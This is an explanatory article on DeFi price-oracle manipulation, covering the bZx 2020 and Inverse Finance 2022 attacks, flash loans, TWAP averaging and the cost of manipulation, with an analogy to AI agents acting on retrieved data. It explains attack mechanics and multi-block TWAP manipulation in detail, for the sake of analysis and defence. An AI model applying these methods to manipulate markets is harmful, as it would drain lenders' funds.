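# What DeFi oracle attacks teach about AI agents that act on external data

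## Price oracles, flash loans and AI agents

Decentralized finance (DeFi) means lending, trading and other financial services that programs on a blockchain carry out without a bank or broker. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share and update together. A DeFi lending program needs asset prices, and it usually gets them from outside its own code. Since 2020, attackers have repeatedly made money by distorting these prices, often for only a moment. The program lends against the false price, and the people who supplied the money bear the loss.

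Like DeFi protocols that rely on price oracles, AI agents act on outside data. These systems, built on large language models, use tools to search the web, read documents and query databases, and then to spend money, change code or send messages based on the results. DeFi's attacks and repairs are mostly public, which makes them useful evidence about programs that act on outside data.

### Smart contracts and the data they need

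A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs automatically when someone sends it a transaction and its conditions are met. Every computer in the network runs the same code on the same inputs and must reach the same result, so a contract can't fetch a web page, which might differ from one computer to the next. It has to get data from outside the blockchain through an oracle, a service or program that supplies smart contracts with data, usually a price.

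*The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, describes two developers who write a contract that moves cryptocurrency from one to the other depending on the temperature in a certain city on a certain date. An oracle reports the temperature and the contract pays. But if one developer collects when the reading is below 10°C, that developer has a reason to bribe whoever runs the oracle or to tamper with the thermometer, and the contract will pay even if the reading is false. Nobody can correct the reading once it is on the chain, so a contract that made daily payments for a year based on that one reading would keep paying after everyone knew about the fraud.

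DeFi protocols, which are applications built from smart contracts, depend heavily on oracle data and cannot verify it, according to *A Survey of DeFi Security* (2022). A protocol that takes its price from a single exchange treats that price as correct however it moves.

### From a reported price to a borrowing limit

A lending contract cannot take a defaulting borrower to court. It asks for collateral instead: assets that the borrower pledges against the loan and forfeits by not repaying. The collateral has to be worth more than the loan, typically between 125% and 150% of it, as Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020) report in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*. The limit on what someone can borrow is then simple arithmetic:

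borrowing limit = quantity of collateral × reported price ÷ required ratio

Suppose a borrower deposits 100 tokens worth $3 each, and the required collateral ratio is 150%. If the oracle reports the price accurately, the borrower can take out at most $300 ÷ 1.5, or $200. The collateral is worth more than the loan, so the borrower has a strong incentive to repay.

If the oracle reports $6, the limit becomes $400. The borrower can take the $400, abandon tokens worth $300 and end up $100 ahead, while the lenders are $100 short. The safety margin absorbs some error. At a reported price of $4.50, the limit would equal the true value of the collateral, so walking away is profitable only above that price. The loss happens without anyone breaking into anything, because the contract applied its rule correctly to a wrong price.

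A false price can also hurt borrowers who did nothing to cause it. When a debt grows too large relative to its collateral, lending contracts let outsiders pay off the debt and take the collateral at a discount, a process called liquidation. In 2020 someone briefly pushed up the price of Dai, a token meant to stay at one dollar, which made debts in Dai look too large for their collateral. Duley and colleagues write that this led to the liquidation of around $89 million on the lending platform Compound.

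### How a liquidity pool sets its price

DeFi's builders wanted to avoid trusted third parties for data as well as for custody of money, so an exchange on the same blockchain was an obvious source for prices. Qin and colleagues describe reading prices from such an exchange as a common method. The problem is the way many of these exchanges set their prices.

Many decentralized exchanges use a liquidity pool instead of a list of offers from buyers and sellers. The pool is a reserve of two or more tokens that anyone can trade against at a price set by a formula. The simplest formula is the constant-product rule. If a pool holds *x* of one token and *y* of another, every trade must leave *x* × *y* unchanged, ignoring fees.

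Qin and colleagues give the example of a pool that holds 10 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 10 WBTC, a token that stands for bitcoin. The starting price is 1 ETH per WBTC, and the product of the two amounts must stay at 100. If a trader buys 5 WBTC, 5 remain, so the pool must end up with 20 ETH and the trader has to put in 10. The trader pays 2 ETH per WBTC, twice the starting price. Traders call this difference slippage.

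The purchase has moved the pool's own price even further. With 20 ETH and 5 WBTC in reserve, the spot price (the current price for the next small trade) is 20 ÷ 5, or 4 ETH, four times what it was before the purchase. A lending contract that read the pool at that moment would value WBTC collateral at 4 ETH each. That reading would be accurate for what the pool now charges, but it wouldn't show that WBTC is worth 4 ETH anywhere else.

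A trade moves the price less in a larger pool. Buying the same 5 WBTC from a pool of 1,000 ETH and 1,000 WBTC costs about 5.03 ETH and shifts the spot price by about 1%. A price from a small pool is therefore much weaker evidence of value than a price from a large one, but the lending contract receives only the price in either case.

Other traders correct a manipulated price through arbitrage, which means trading on a price difference between markets. If WBTC sells for 4 ETH in one pool and 1 ETH everywhere else, they sell into the expensive pool until the gap closes, and their profit comes from whoever pushed the price up. So a manipulator needs a lot of money and has to use the false price before the arbitrageurs arrive. In 2020 a new kind of loan, the flash loan, made both much easier.

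### Flash loans

A blockchain transaction can contain a long series of operations, and it is atomic: either all of them take effect or none do. A flash loan is an unsecured loan that exploits this property by putting the borrowing and the repayment inside one transaction. Mandin (2025), in *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, sets out the sequence for the basic version:

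1. The user calls a smart contract written for the occasion.
2. That contract asks the lender's contract for a certain amount of a certain token.
3. The lender's contract sends it.
4. The user's contract carries out whatever operations its author programmed.
5. The user's contract returns the full amount, sometimes with a fee.

If any step fails, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, and the user loses only the processing fee. The lender runs no risk of default, so it doesn't need to know who the borrower is or ask for collateral. The only limit on the loan is the size of the lending pool. By September 2020 the largest pool, at the lending platform Aave, offered more than $1 billion at a fee of 0.09%, according to Qin and colleagues.

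A flash loan gives the manipulator enough money to move a price. It also prevents other traders from stepping in partway, since all the operations happen within a single transaction. Mandin identifies the price oracle attack as the most common exploit involving flash loans. In Mandin's general description, the attacker uses a very large sum to skew the price in a pool, borrows a disproportionate amount of another token at the skewed price, and defaults on that second, collateralised loan. The attacker does repay the flash loan, because otherwise the whole transaction would be reversed. The first flash loan on Aave took place on 17 January 2020, and attackers used flash loans against the trading and lending platform bZx the following month.

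Most flash loans are used for arbitrage, not theft. Mandin counts nearly 24 million flash loans across 11 blockchains up to January 2025, worth more than $3 trillion, with over $2 trillion of that in 2024. More than three quarters were for arbitrage, and the median arbitrage loan was around $100 or less, while loans used in exploits averaged millions of dollars. About 13% of all the loans fit no known use, and because their average size is closer to that of the exploit loans, Mandin suspects that many were unreported attacks.

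A lender that values collateral at the spot price of a thin market is exposed to anyone with enough capital to move that price, borrowed or not, so the flash loan itself is not the flaw. *A Survey of DeFi Security* gives the example of Vee Finance, which relied on a single price oracle and lost $35 million in 2021. The attack also exploited errors in the contract's own safety check on prices.

### AI agents and retrieved data

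An AI agent works in a loop. A user sets a task in everyday language, such as finding a supplier for a part and placing an order. The language model produces a request to use a tool, such as a web search or a database query. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result as text to the model's input, next to the user's instructions. The model then produces another request, and the loop repeats until a request has an effect in the world, such as placing the order, installing a software package or editing a file. Retrieved data is anything the agent reads from outside while it works, including web pages, documents, database results and tool outputs.

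An agent's search tool plays roughly the same role as a lending contract's oracle. The tool may accurately return a web page stating that a supplier holds a safety certificate, just as an oracle may accurately relay a pool's price. But the page can still be false, in which case the agent orders from a supplier that has no certificate.

In both cases a program acts on a report it cannot check, and someone else gains if the report is false. A faulty thermometer's errors have nothing to do with anyone's interests, but an attacker who manipulates a report chooses the direction and timing of the error for their own gain. A data source's accuracy in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. For example, a pool can show a fair price all year and a false one in the single transaction that drains the lender's funds.

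The comparison between lending contracts and AI agents has limits. A lending contract applies a formula to a number, whereas an agent reads language, which can also contain instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, meaning that an agent treats text in retrieved data as an instruction. A false-data attack falsifies the facts an agent reads without giving it any instruction. The DeFi price attacks resemble false-data attacks much more closely, because the attacker changes the data the contract uses and leaves its rules alone.

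A contract is also more limited than an agent in what it can check, because it makes only the checks its developers programmed. An agent can run a second search, or its model may flag a claim as implausible based on its training. However, an agent may respond differently to the same false page from one run to the next, while anyone can work out in advance how a contract will respond to a given price. The agent's additional checks help only if they still work when someone is trying to defeat them, which needs to be tested by experiment.

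### The size of the record

Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain data, estimated that DeFi protocols lost $403.2 million in 41 separate oracle manipulation attacks in 2022. Writers on DeFi quote this figure most readily. *The Oracle Problem* (2023) reproduces the sentence containing it, and Duley and colleagues also rely on it. The Daily Hodl (2023), covering the Chainalysis post in March of that year, gave $386.2 million for the same 41 attacks, so Chainalysis probably revised the amount after publication. On either figure, the average attack cost a little under $10 million, but the attack on the exchange Mango Markets cost about $100 million, roughly a quarter of the year's total.

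In *SoK*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) collected 181 DeFi incidents on the Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain blockchains between April 2018 and April 2022, with total losses of at least $3.24 billion. Manipulation of on-chain price oracles played a part in 28 of the incidents (15%), but few of the academic papers they surveyed dealt with it. They drew the incidents from three public lists that do not document how they choose their entries, so the 15% is a share of publicised incidents, and the share of all incidents could be higher or lower.

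In 103 of their cases (56%), the attacker put the attacking contract on the blockchain in one transaction and triggered it in a later one. Defenders could have seen the code in that interval, before it did any harm. For attacks on protocol design, which include on-chain oracle manipulation, the interval averaged about an hour but varied widely.

Few victims used the gap between the two steps to respond. Zhou and colleagues found that 87 victims had an emergency pause, a kind of circuit breaker, which is a rule that pauses or limits action when data or losses leave a set range. Only 51 of them paused within 48 hours of the start of the incident, and only one did so within the first hour. A monitoring program can act well within an hour, but a team of people who may be asleep would struggle to. In 2022 the researchers knew of no tool that could analyse a suspicious contract in time, and they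 suggest that this may be why attackers did not combine the two steps. If so, better monitoring would give attackers a reason to close the gap, and the 56% figure could fall.

Some evidence suggests that attackers have since shifted away from manipulating prices. Chowdhary (2026), in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*, reports on a study by Tim Hall of the University of Winchester and Remo Stieger, published in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. Hall and Stieger counted 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion, and sorted them into attacks on price feeds and attacks on flaws in a protocol's logic. Logic flaws accounted for 28% of the losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that.

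These percentages are shares of the dollars lost, and thefts of $10 million or more made up over 88% of the losses. The largest attack took $197 million and an attack on a protocol's voting system took $181 million, together almost a third of the total, so the date of one or two big thefts can shift the percentages a good deal. The shift may well be real, but attacks on price feeds still accounted for 45% of flash-loan losses in the later period, and a count of flash-loan attacks omits anyone who moved a price with their own money.

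## bZx, February 2020: a loan priced from two thin markets

The lending and trading platform bZx lost money to two flash-loan attacks in February 2020. The attack of 15 February exploited a flaw in its logic, and the attack of 18 February exploited a false price. (Some accounts give both dates a day earlier, probably because of time zones.)

### The attack of 18 February

Qin and colleagues traced the transaction. The collateral was sUSD, a token from the trading platform Synthetix that is supposed to stay at one dollar. bZx priced it from two markets. One was a liquidity pool on Uniswap, a decentralized exchange, and the other was a reserve of tokens on Kyber, an exchange that fills each order from whichever of its reserves offers the best rate. Before the attack, 1 ETH was worth 268.30 sUSD. Both markets were thin. The Uniswap pool held about 880 ETH and 243,000 sUSD, or roughly a quarter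 of a million dollars on each side.

The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH from bZx and spent 900 ETH of it on sUSD in these two markets. The purchases pushed up the price of sUSD so far that one ETH bought only 106.05 sUSD on Uniswap and 108.44 on Kyber. The attacker then spent another 3,518 ETH on sUSD from Synthetix, which was still selling it at the old rate, and pledged all the sUSD to bZx as collateral.

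bZx used the more cautious of its two readings, the one that valued sUSD lower. This made almost no difference, because the attacker had moved both.

| | At the true rate | At the rate bZx used |
|---|---|---|
| sUSD per ETH | 268.30 | 108.44 |
| Value of 1,099,841 sUSD | 4,099 ETH | 10,142 ETH |
| Largest loan at 150% collateral | 2,733 ETH | 6,762 ETH |

The contract lent 6,799 ETH, about half a percent more than the published rate implies. The attacker repaid the flash loan, kept 2,381 ETH (about $635,000) and paid $119 in transaction fees.

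At the true rate, the same sUSD would have supported a loan of about 2,730 ETH, so bZx lent roughly two and a half times what its own rule allowed. The attacker abandoned collateral worth 4,099 ETH, which left the lenders 2,700 ETH short. *bZx to Compensate Victims Following $1M Loss in Multiple Hacks* (Shome, 2020) reports that the collateral later sold for 4,099.31 ETH, which supports that valuation.

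A comparison with almost any other market would have exposed the error. Qin and colleagues note that other DeFi platforms still showed 268.30 sUSD per ETH, and Synthetix was selling sUSD at about that rate within the same transaction. Even without a second market, a contract could have rejected a price of more than $2 for a token meant to be worth $1.

### The skipped check of 15 February

In the earlier attack, bZx bought at a bad price with its lenders' money. The attacker put up 1,300 ETH and had bZx open a much larger bet that ETH would fall against WBTC, a token that represents bitcoin. To do this, bZx sold 5,638 ETH into a Uniswap pool that held only 2,818 ETH and 77 WBTC. It received 51 WBTC, paying nearly 110 ETH for each, while the rate just before the trade was under 37.

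The attacker had borrowed 112 WBTC on Compound, which they then sold into the same pool at the inflated price. Qin and colleagues put the attacker's profit at 1,194 ETH, or about $350,000, and the loss to bZx's lenders at 2,331 ETH.

After bZx's purchase, the position was worth less than the debt behind it. bZx's code contained a check that should have cancelled the whole transaction in this situation, but the code did not invoke it properly. In a statement quoted in CryptoSlate's *DeFi lending protocol bZx exploit leads to a $1 million loss*, bZx said it now required the check to run "even in the case of overcollateralized loans". The code had evidently treated the loan as safe and skipped the check.

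The evidence suggests that the first bZx attack was not an oracle attack, although *Flash Crash for Cash* (Oosthoek, 2021), a survey of early DeFi incidents, counts both bZx attacks as oracle attacks. *10 Quick and Dirty Facts about the bZx Hacks*, by the security company Quantstamp, states that the attacker targeted Uniswap because a large order would move its price, and that Uniswap was not serving as an oracle. Korantin Auguste, a former Google engineer whose analysis appears in The Block's *bZx exploit*, also concluded that this was not an oracle bug. A better price feed would not have helped, because the code never made the comparison that needed a price.

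bZx paused trading and made three repairs. It forced the check to run every time, withdrew the tokens involved and capped the size of trades. It did not change where its prices came from. Less than six hours after bZx resumed, the second attacker struck, according to Kohli, in *Announcing DeFi Audits & The Holistic bZx Post-Mortem*. Kohli adds that the flash loan in the second attack came from a new feature that bZx had released alongside its urgent patch, without an audit.

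### The warning of September 2019

bZx had reason to expect the price attack. On 30 September 2019, the security researcher samczsun showed in *Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit* that bZx and another platform, DDEX, accepted prices from on-chain exchanges without validating them. The post also describes how bZx responded as samczsun reported a series of weaknesses.

bZx took its prices from Kyber and accepted only reserves that Kyber's team had approved, on the assumption that approved reserves gave correct rates. But one approved reserve took its rate from orders that anyone could post. bZx responded by restricting which tokens it accepted as collateral. samczsun then found that Dai, an accepted token, had the same weakness, and bZx switched to a separate price feed for Dai. Next, samczsun found an accepted token whose reserve took its rate from a Uniswap pool.

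bZx's final repair was more general. It added a spread check, which rejected a loan if the gap between the buying and selling rates was too wide. In samczsun's assessment, this would work as long as each token had at least one reserve on Kyber that nobody could manipulate, which was then true of every accepted token. In February 2020 the attacker moved both of the markets behind the sUSD price, so for sUSD that condition evidently did not hold.

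samczsun traced the problem to two meanings of an accurate rate. For an exchange, a rate is accurate if a trade can go through at that rate. A lender needs a rate close to fair market value, which is a stricter requirement. bZx had relied on Kyber for the second kind of accuracy when Kyber offered only the first.

DDEX chose a simpler repair, limiting the price its contract would accept for Dai to between $0.95 and $1.05. A similar limit on sUSD would have stopped the attack of 18 February, because the gain depended on valuing the token at more than twice its target. But such a limit is only possible for a token with a known target price, and it gives a wrong answer if the token really loses its value.

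Later that year, samczsun's *So you want to use a price oracle* (2020) described the second bZx attack as essentially the one in the 2019 post, with a different token and exchange. *Fulcrum had a $2.5m vulnerability over a month ago*, by the developers of the trading service 1inch, attributed both February attacks to problems that samczsun had already reported. That is too broad, since samczsun's post concerned false prices and the first attack depended on a skipped check. 1inch also had a stake in the matter, because it had heard that bZx's team suspected it of carrying out the attacks.

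### What bZx changed

In March 2020, bZx co-founder Kyle Kistner published a review of both attacks. The Block's *bZx outlines changes in development framework after DeFi lending protocol exploits* (2020) reports that bZx was designing a new oracle to combine prices from Uniswap's next version and two oracle services, Chainlink and Band. In the meantime, bZx would rely on Chainlink alone.

bZx was therefore depending on a single provider again, but one that combines reports from several operators, so a large trade in a single small pool should no longer have been enough to set the price. That protection depends on where the provider gets its own data. samczsun describes an attack on Synthetix in December 2019 in which someone moved an outside feed by trading on Uniswap, probably because the feed was itself reading Uniswap's price.

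Kistner also promised to open new features to public review and never to release unaudited code again. He thought fuller testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that code meets its specification) could have helped against the first attack, and that an economic audit would have been particularly valuable against the second. Ordinary tests can reveal that a check fails to run, but in the second attack, on 18 February, the loan calculation worked as designed. The flaw was that someone could profit from feeding it a bad price.

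Oosthoek records that in September 2020, after these changes, attackers exploited a different flaw in bZx's code to inflate their own token balances.

Kistner said that the company and the protocol's stakeholders were absorbing the February losses, so users would not bear them. Shome reports that the plan was to pay the proceeds of the abandoned collateral to lenders as interest and let an insurance fund grow until 2285, when it would be able to cover the shortfall. Kohli objected that the platform no longer held enough assets to back all its deposits, so the last people to withdraw could lose their money.

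### When a false price pays

Manipulating a price pays when the gain from the false report exceeds the cost of producing it. *SecPLF* (2024), a paper on protecting lending protocols, defines the attacker's profit as the loan obtained minus the cost of the attack. Separating the value of the collateral from the cost of moving the price makes the sum clearer:

profit = (loan − true value of collateral) − cost of moving the price − fees

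On 18 February, the loan exceeded the true value of the collateral by 2,700 ETH. To move the price, the attacker spent 900 ETH on about 156,000 sUSD worth only 581 ETH, a loss of 319 ETH. That left the attacker with 2,381 ETH, and the fees came to less than half an ETH. Mudit's *bZx Hacked Again! Hacker made more than 2378 ETH* puts the cost of moving the price slightly higher, at 338 ETH, and notes that the attacker might have been on the other side of those trades and so not have lost that money.

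The cost depends on how deep the market is. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, define it as the smallest trading loss that will move the reported price by a given factor, with the attacker's tokens valued at the true price. For a constant-product pool, the cost of moving the price by a factor *r* is

cost = *y* × (√*r* + 1/√*r* − 2)

where *y* is the pool's reserve of the asset in which the price is quoted. Doubling a price costs about 12% of that reserve, and quadrupling it costs 50%. The Uniswap pool held 880 ETH, and the attacker multiplied the price of sUSD there by about 2.6. The formula gives a cost of just over 200 ETH, close to the 196 ETH that the trades recorded by Qin and colleagues imply.

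The attacker's gain depends on how much the contract will lend against the collateral. Most of the sUSD came from Synthetix at a fair price, but the contract valued all of it at the false rate from two small markets. The attack would have stayed profitable even if moving the price had cost eight times as much. A lender can therefore protect itself by reading prices from a deeper market, which raises the cost of an attack, or by limiting how much it lends against a thinly traded token, which reduces the gain. For an AI agent, the same comparison is between the cost of planting a false document and the value of the action the agent takes as a result.

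Some attacks cost much less than the formula gives, because the attacker does not keep the tokens. In samczsun's worked example, a user buys ETH to push up its price, takes out an oversized loan against other ETH, and then sells the purchased ETH back to the same pool. If nobody else trades in between, the user recovers the original money and loses only the trading fees. A deep pool then mainly raises the amount of money the attacker briefly needs.

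A large enough fee can still deter manipulation. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) simulates a pool of 10,000 tokens and 28 million stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a steady value). With a 0.1% fee, briefly distorting the price could be profitable within a limited range, but above 0.17% it never was. Uniswap version 2 charges 0.3%, but the 0.17% threshold is specific to this example because the potential gain also depends on the size of the loans that rely on the pool's price.

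Flash loans removed the need for capital but barely changed the cost of moving a price. The attacker of 18 February spent 4,418 ETH, then worth well over $1 million, on trades whose true loss was 319 ETH. *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025) proves that this kind of attack also works without a flash loan if the attacker already has enough of the right tokens.

*Oracles in Decentralized Finance* (Aspembitova and Bentley, 2022) calculates both the cost of an attack and the capital it requires, and treats an attack as unlikely if few people could afford it. That reasoning fails when the whole attack fits into one transaction. Kohli wrote after the bZx attacks that it had been too easy to assume a large holder would not risk their capital, and that an attacker no longer needed any capital.

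*Flashot* (2021) lists further flash-loan attacks on prices between October and December 2020, including one that took $26.6 million from the investment platform Harvest, about forty times the proceeds of the bZx price attack. Each of these attacks needed a false price for only part of a single transaction. In the days after the bZx attacks, The Defiant's *Arbs Exploit DeFi to Make $900k in Seconds* reported that Uniswap's founder, Hayden Adams, considered current market prices riskier than prices averaged over time. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, said that the planned version 2 of Uniswap would have resisted the attacks.

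## Inverse Finance, April 2022: a time-weighted price that was still moved

Version 2 of Uniswap let other contracts read an average price from its pools as well as the current one. Buterin had said this version would resist attacks like those on bZx. The time-weighted average price (TWAP) became a common defence for lending platforms. In April 2022, an attacker took about $15.6 million from Inverse Finance, a lender that relied on a TWAP. The average was meant to cover 30 minutes, but it covered only 15 seconds.

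### How the average works

A pool that supports a TWAP keeps a running total. Whenever the price changes, the pool's contract multiplies the old price by the number of seconds it lasted and adds the result to the total. A lending contract reads the total at two moments and divides the increase by the time between them. *ACon²* (2022), a paper on blockchain oracles, gives the formula:

TWAP = (*C*₁ − *C*₀) ÷ (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

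Here *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the running totals at the times *t*₀ and *t*₁.

Suppose a token trades at $3 for half an hour, except that someone pushes it to $30 for 12 seconds, the time Ethereum now takes to add one block. The half-hour contains 150 blocks, so the average is (149 × $3 + 1 × $30) ÷ 150, or $3.18, which is only 6% above $3.

Version 3 of Uniswap uses a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the prices and so gives extreme values less weight.

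| Time at ten times the true price | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 block of 150 | 6% too high | about 1.5% too high |
| 75 blocks of 150 | 5.5 times the true price | about 3.2 times the true price |

Either average fails if someone can hold the false price for long enough.

### Arbitrage and the cost of holding a price

The false price in the second bZx attack existed only between two steps of a single transaction. A price like that lasts zero seconds, so it adds nothing to the running total. To move an average, the false price has to last until at least the next block. A flash loan has to be repaid before then, so the manipulator needs another source of money.

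The money an attacker spends to push up the price is at risk as soon as the false price becomes public, because arbitrageurs can take it by selling into the pool in the next block. Holding the price up for ten blocks means taking that loss ten times. Averaging the price over time gives these traders time to act, and ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022) attributes the security of TWAP oracles to them.

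AI agents cannot count on the same help. Someone may correct a false web page, but doing so rarely brings a quick profit, and the page can stay up for years. Lasting a long time is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy for a document than for a price in a busy market.

The drawback of averaging is stale data. Suppose a token's true price drops suddenly from $100 to $50 and stays there. Ten minutes later, a 30-minute average still reads about $83, so a lender that requires 150% collateral would lend about $56 against a token worth $50. For the first 15 minutes after the drop, anyone could buy tokens at the new price, borrow against them and profit by not repaying. Austin Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister (2022), researchers at Uniswap Labs, acknowledge this danger in *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake* and suggest that lenders avoid collateral whose price could plausibly jump that far. They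 report that most protocols using a TWAP chose a 30-minute window.

A longer window makes manipulation harder but increases the lag. *Median prices as alternative to TWAP* points out that a median over time ignores extreme values, however large, unless an attacker can sustain them for half the window. Storing enough past prices to compute a median on a blockchain is expensive, so *Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) estimates it instead, combining estimates from windows of different lengths to reduce the delay. On 4.13 million prices from 2022 and 2023, this method cut the delay by 49.3% and the average price error by 15.3% compared with a TWAP. It still assumes a limit on how many prices in the window an attacker can falsify.

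### The attack of 2 April 2022

Inverse Finance's lending platform, Anchor, accepted Inverse's own token, INV, as collateral. Anchor priced INV using a time-weighted average price (TWAP) oracle on the Keep3r network, which read a pool on the exchange SushiSwap. The security company CertiK's report *Inverse Finance 02 April 2022* (2022) states that the pool held 432 INV and 46 ETH. That was roughly $160,000 on each side, less than in the Uniswap pool behind the second bZx attack.

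The attacker spent 300 ETH on 374 INV in this pool, leaving it with 57.7 INV and 346 ETH. This raised the spot price of INV 56-fold, from about 0.11 ETH to 6 ETH. The attacker then spent 200 ETH on 1,372 INV in a different pool, at around $500 per INV, and deposited all 1,746 INV on Anchor.

The oracle priced INV at $20,926 per token, according to Inverse's post-mortem, *INV Price Manipulation Incident*, by Patb. At that price the collateral was worth $36.5 million. Rekt's *Inverse Finance* puts its fair value at $644,000, or about $370 per token. The attacker borrowed 1,588 ETH, 94 WBTC, about 4 million DOLA (Inverse's own dollar token) and 39 YFI (another DeFi project's token) against the collateral.

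As in the bZx attack, the attacker moved the price in one thin market and bought most of the collateral more cheaply elsewhere. The attacker paid 300 ETH for INV worth only about 40 ETH, so moving the price cost about 260 ETH, or about $900,000. The cost formula for a constant-product pool gives the same figure. In total, the attacker spent 500 ETH, about $1.7 million, and borrowed roughly nine times as much.

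Patb gives the amount borrowed as $15.6 million, the same figure as in CoinDesk's *DeFi Lender Inverse Finance Exploited for $15.6M* (2022). CertiK lists the same tokens but puts the loss at about $14.5 million, probably because it converted them to dollars at different prices. Beosin's *The Analysis of Inverse Finance's Price Manipulation Attack* (2022) estimates the profit at about $15 million.

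Patb and CertiK agree that the attacker did not use a flash loan. CoinDesk reports that the attacker first withdrew 901 ETH, about $3 million, from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. The TWAP therefore did force the attacker to supply the money and expose it to the market between two blocks.

### A 30-minute window that lasted 15 seconds

CertiK traced the failure to how the oracle chose the start of its averaging window. The oracle stored the pool's running total from time to time and averaged the price since the last stored value. It should have used only a value at least 30 minutes old. When the attacker borrowed, the oracle used a value stored only 15 seconds earlier.

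The 15-second average covered little more than the manipulated block, so it was in effect a spot price and gave almost no protection. INV's fair price of about $370, multiplied by the 56-fold rise in the pool, is roughly $20,800, very close to the price the oracle reported.

With a true 30-minute window, the same 15 seconds would have raised the arithmetic mean by about 46%, to roughly $540. The attacker's INV would then have counted as less than $950,000 of collateral, and no loan against it could have recovered the $1.7 million spent. *ACon²* attributes the incident mainly to too short a window. The window the oracle used was too short, but the design called for a much longer one. The case is therefore evidence of a faulty implementation, and provides little evidence about how well a correct 30-minute average resists manipulation.

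Arbitrage did not correct the price either. Patb writes that the attacker sent a series of spam transactions, which hid the real one and removed the usual on-chain arbitrage opportunities. No one closed the price gap between SushiSwap and exchanges such as Coinbase, where INV was easier to trade. Rekt adds that the attacker was trying to be first into the next block. Arbitrageurs therefore had almost no time to react.

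Inverse paused borrowing and promised to repay everyone affected. After the price corrected, Anchor liquidated the attacker's INV, which was worth a small fraction of the debt. In June 2022, another attack on Inverse, this time using a flash loan, took about $1.2 million, according to CertiK.

Inverse's current lending market gets most of its prices from Chainlink. Inverse Finance's *Oracle Management* describes two later problems with those feeds. In the first, a pool was out of balance for 12 minutes and the feed for USD0, a dollar token, rose to $1.06, because the feed weighted markets by trading volume and most of the trading was in that pool. Chainlink switched the feed to weighting pools by liquidity in late 2024. The second problem occurred during the sharp market fall of 10 October 2025, when the feed for the CVX token updated too slowly. Chainlink then changed the feed's settings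 so that it would react sooner.

Moola Market, a lender on the Celo blockchain, also lost money to TWAP manipulation, according to the risk-analysis company Chaos Labs. In October 2022 an attacker who started with 243,000 CELO, the blockchain's own currency, carried out what Chaos Labs calls a simple, manual manipulation.

### Holding a price across several blocks

Ten days after the Inverse attack, *TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) challenged the belief that the cost of moving an average rises in proportion to the length of its window. The paper gives two results, both for arithmetic means.

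Their first result was that one very large distortion can cost less than many small ones. ChainSecurity gives the example of an attacker who wants to raise a 100-block average from 1 to 2. The attacker could hold the price at 2 for all 100 blocks or push it to 101 for a single block. By the cost formula for a constant-product pool, doubling the price 100 separate times costs about 12 times the pool's reserve, while one jump to 101 costs about 8 times the reserve. A longer window increases both the saving and the capital the attacker needs at one time.

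The second result is that an attacker can avoid most of the remaining cost by working with someone who produces two blocks in a row. The attacker distorts the price at the end of the first block and reverses the trade at the start of the second, so arbitrageurs see the false price but cannot trade in between. The attacker gets the money back, apart from trading fees, and the oracle still records the false price.

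This became easier to plan in September 2022, when Ethereum moved from proof of work to proof of stake. Under proof of work, nobody could be sure who would produce the next block. Proof of stake draws block producers at random from validators, people or companies that have pledged ETH as security, and the results are public 6 to 13 minutes ahead. ChainSecurity calculated that a validator with 0.15% of all pledged ETH, then worth about $35 million, would get two blocks in a row every 62 days on average.

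With two consecutive blocks, an attacker gets one false reading, which is almost useless for moving a geometric mean. Adams and colleagues calculated what it would take to raise a 30-minute average by 20%, the safety margin they assumed for a typical loan. The table adds an arithmetic mean for comparison.

| False readings among 150 | Required price rise, arithmetic mean | Required price rise, geometric mean |
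|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31-fold | more than 700 billion-fold |
| 2 | 16-fold | about 870,000-fold |
| 30 | 2-fold | about 2.5-fold |

In a large Uniswap pool of ETH and the dollar token USDC, a single false reading of the required size would have taken about $710 billion, more USDC than existed. Two false readings, which require three blocks in a row, would have taken $978 million. Adams and colleagues expected a validator with 1% of the stake to get three blocks in a row about once every five months, and one with 10% to get them 181 times a month. They thought the largest validators would not attack because it would destroy their customers' trust.

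Uniswap Labs had an interest in reassuring its users, but its analysis also sets out the weaknesses. Controlling separate pairs of blocks within the same half-hour serves an attacker almost as well as controlling one longer run, so the published odds of an attack are too low. Smaller pools also take far less money to manipulate than the one in the example. *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the lender Euler moved several markets from TWAP to Chainlink after the change.

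Adams and colleagues suggested limiting how far each new reading can move from the last. With a limit of about 2.5-fold, an attacker would need 30 false readings to raise the average by 20%. They put the chance of this at 1 in 2,000 per half-hour for a validator with 30% of the stake, roughly the share of the largest staking service, Lido. That is about once every six weeks, so the limit would make attacks rarer but still possible for the biggest validators. It would also slow the oracle's response to a real jump in price.

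Later researchers looked for signs that anyone was exploiting control of consecutive blocks. Most validators auction the right to assemble their blocks to specialists called builders, so a builder planning such an attack should be willing to bid more for the next block. In *Multi-block MEV*, Jensen, von Wachter and Ross (2023) found that a single staking pool sometimes received five or even seven blocks in a row, and looked for builders whose winning bids rose over consecutive blocks. They described their results as preliminary and inconclusive. (MEV, maximal extractable value, is the profit available to whoever chooses and orders a block's transactions.)

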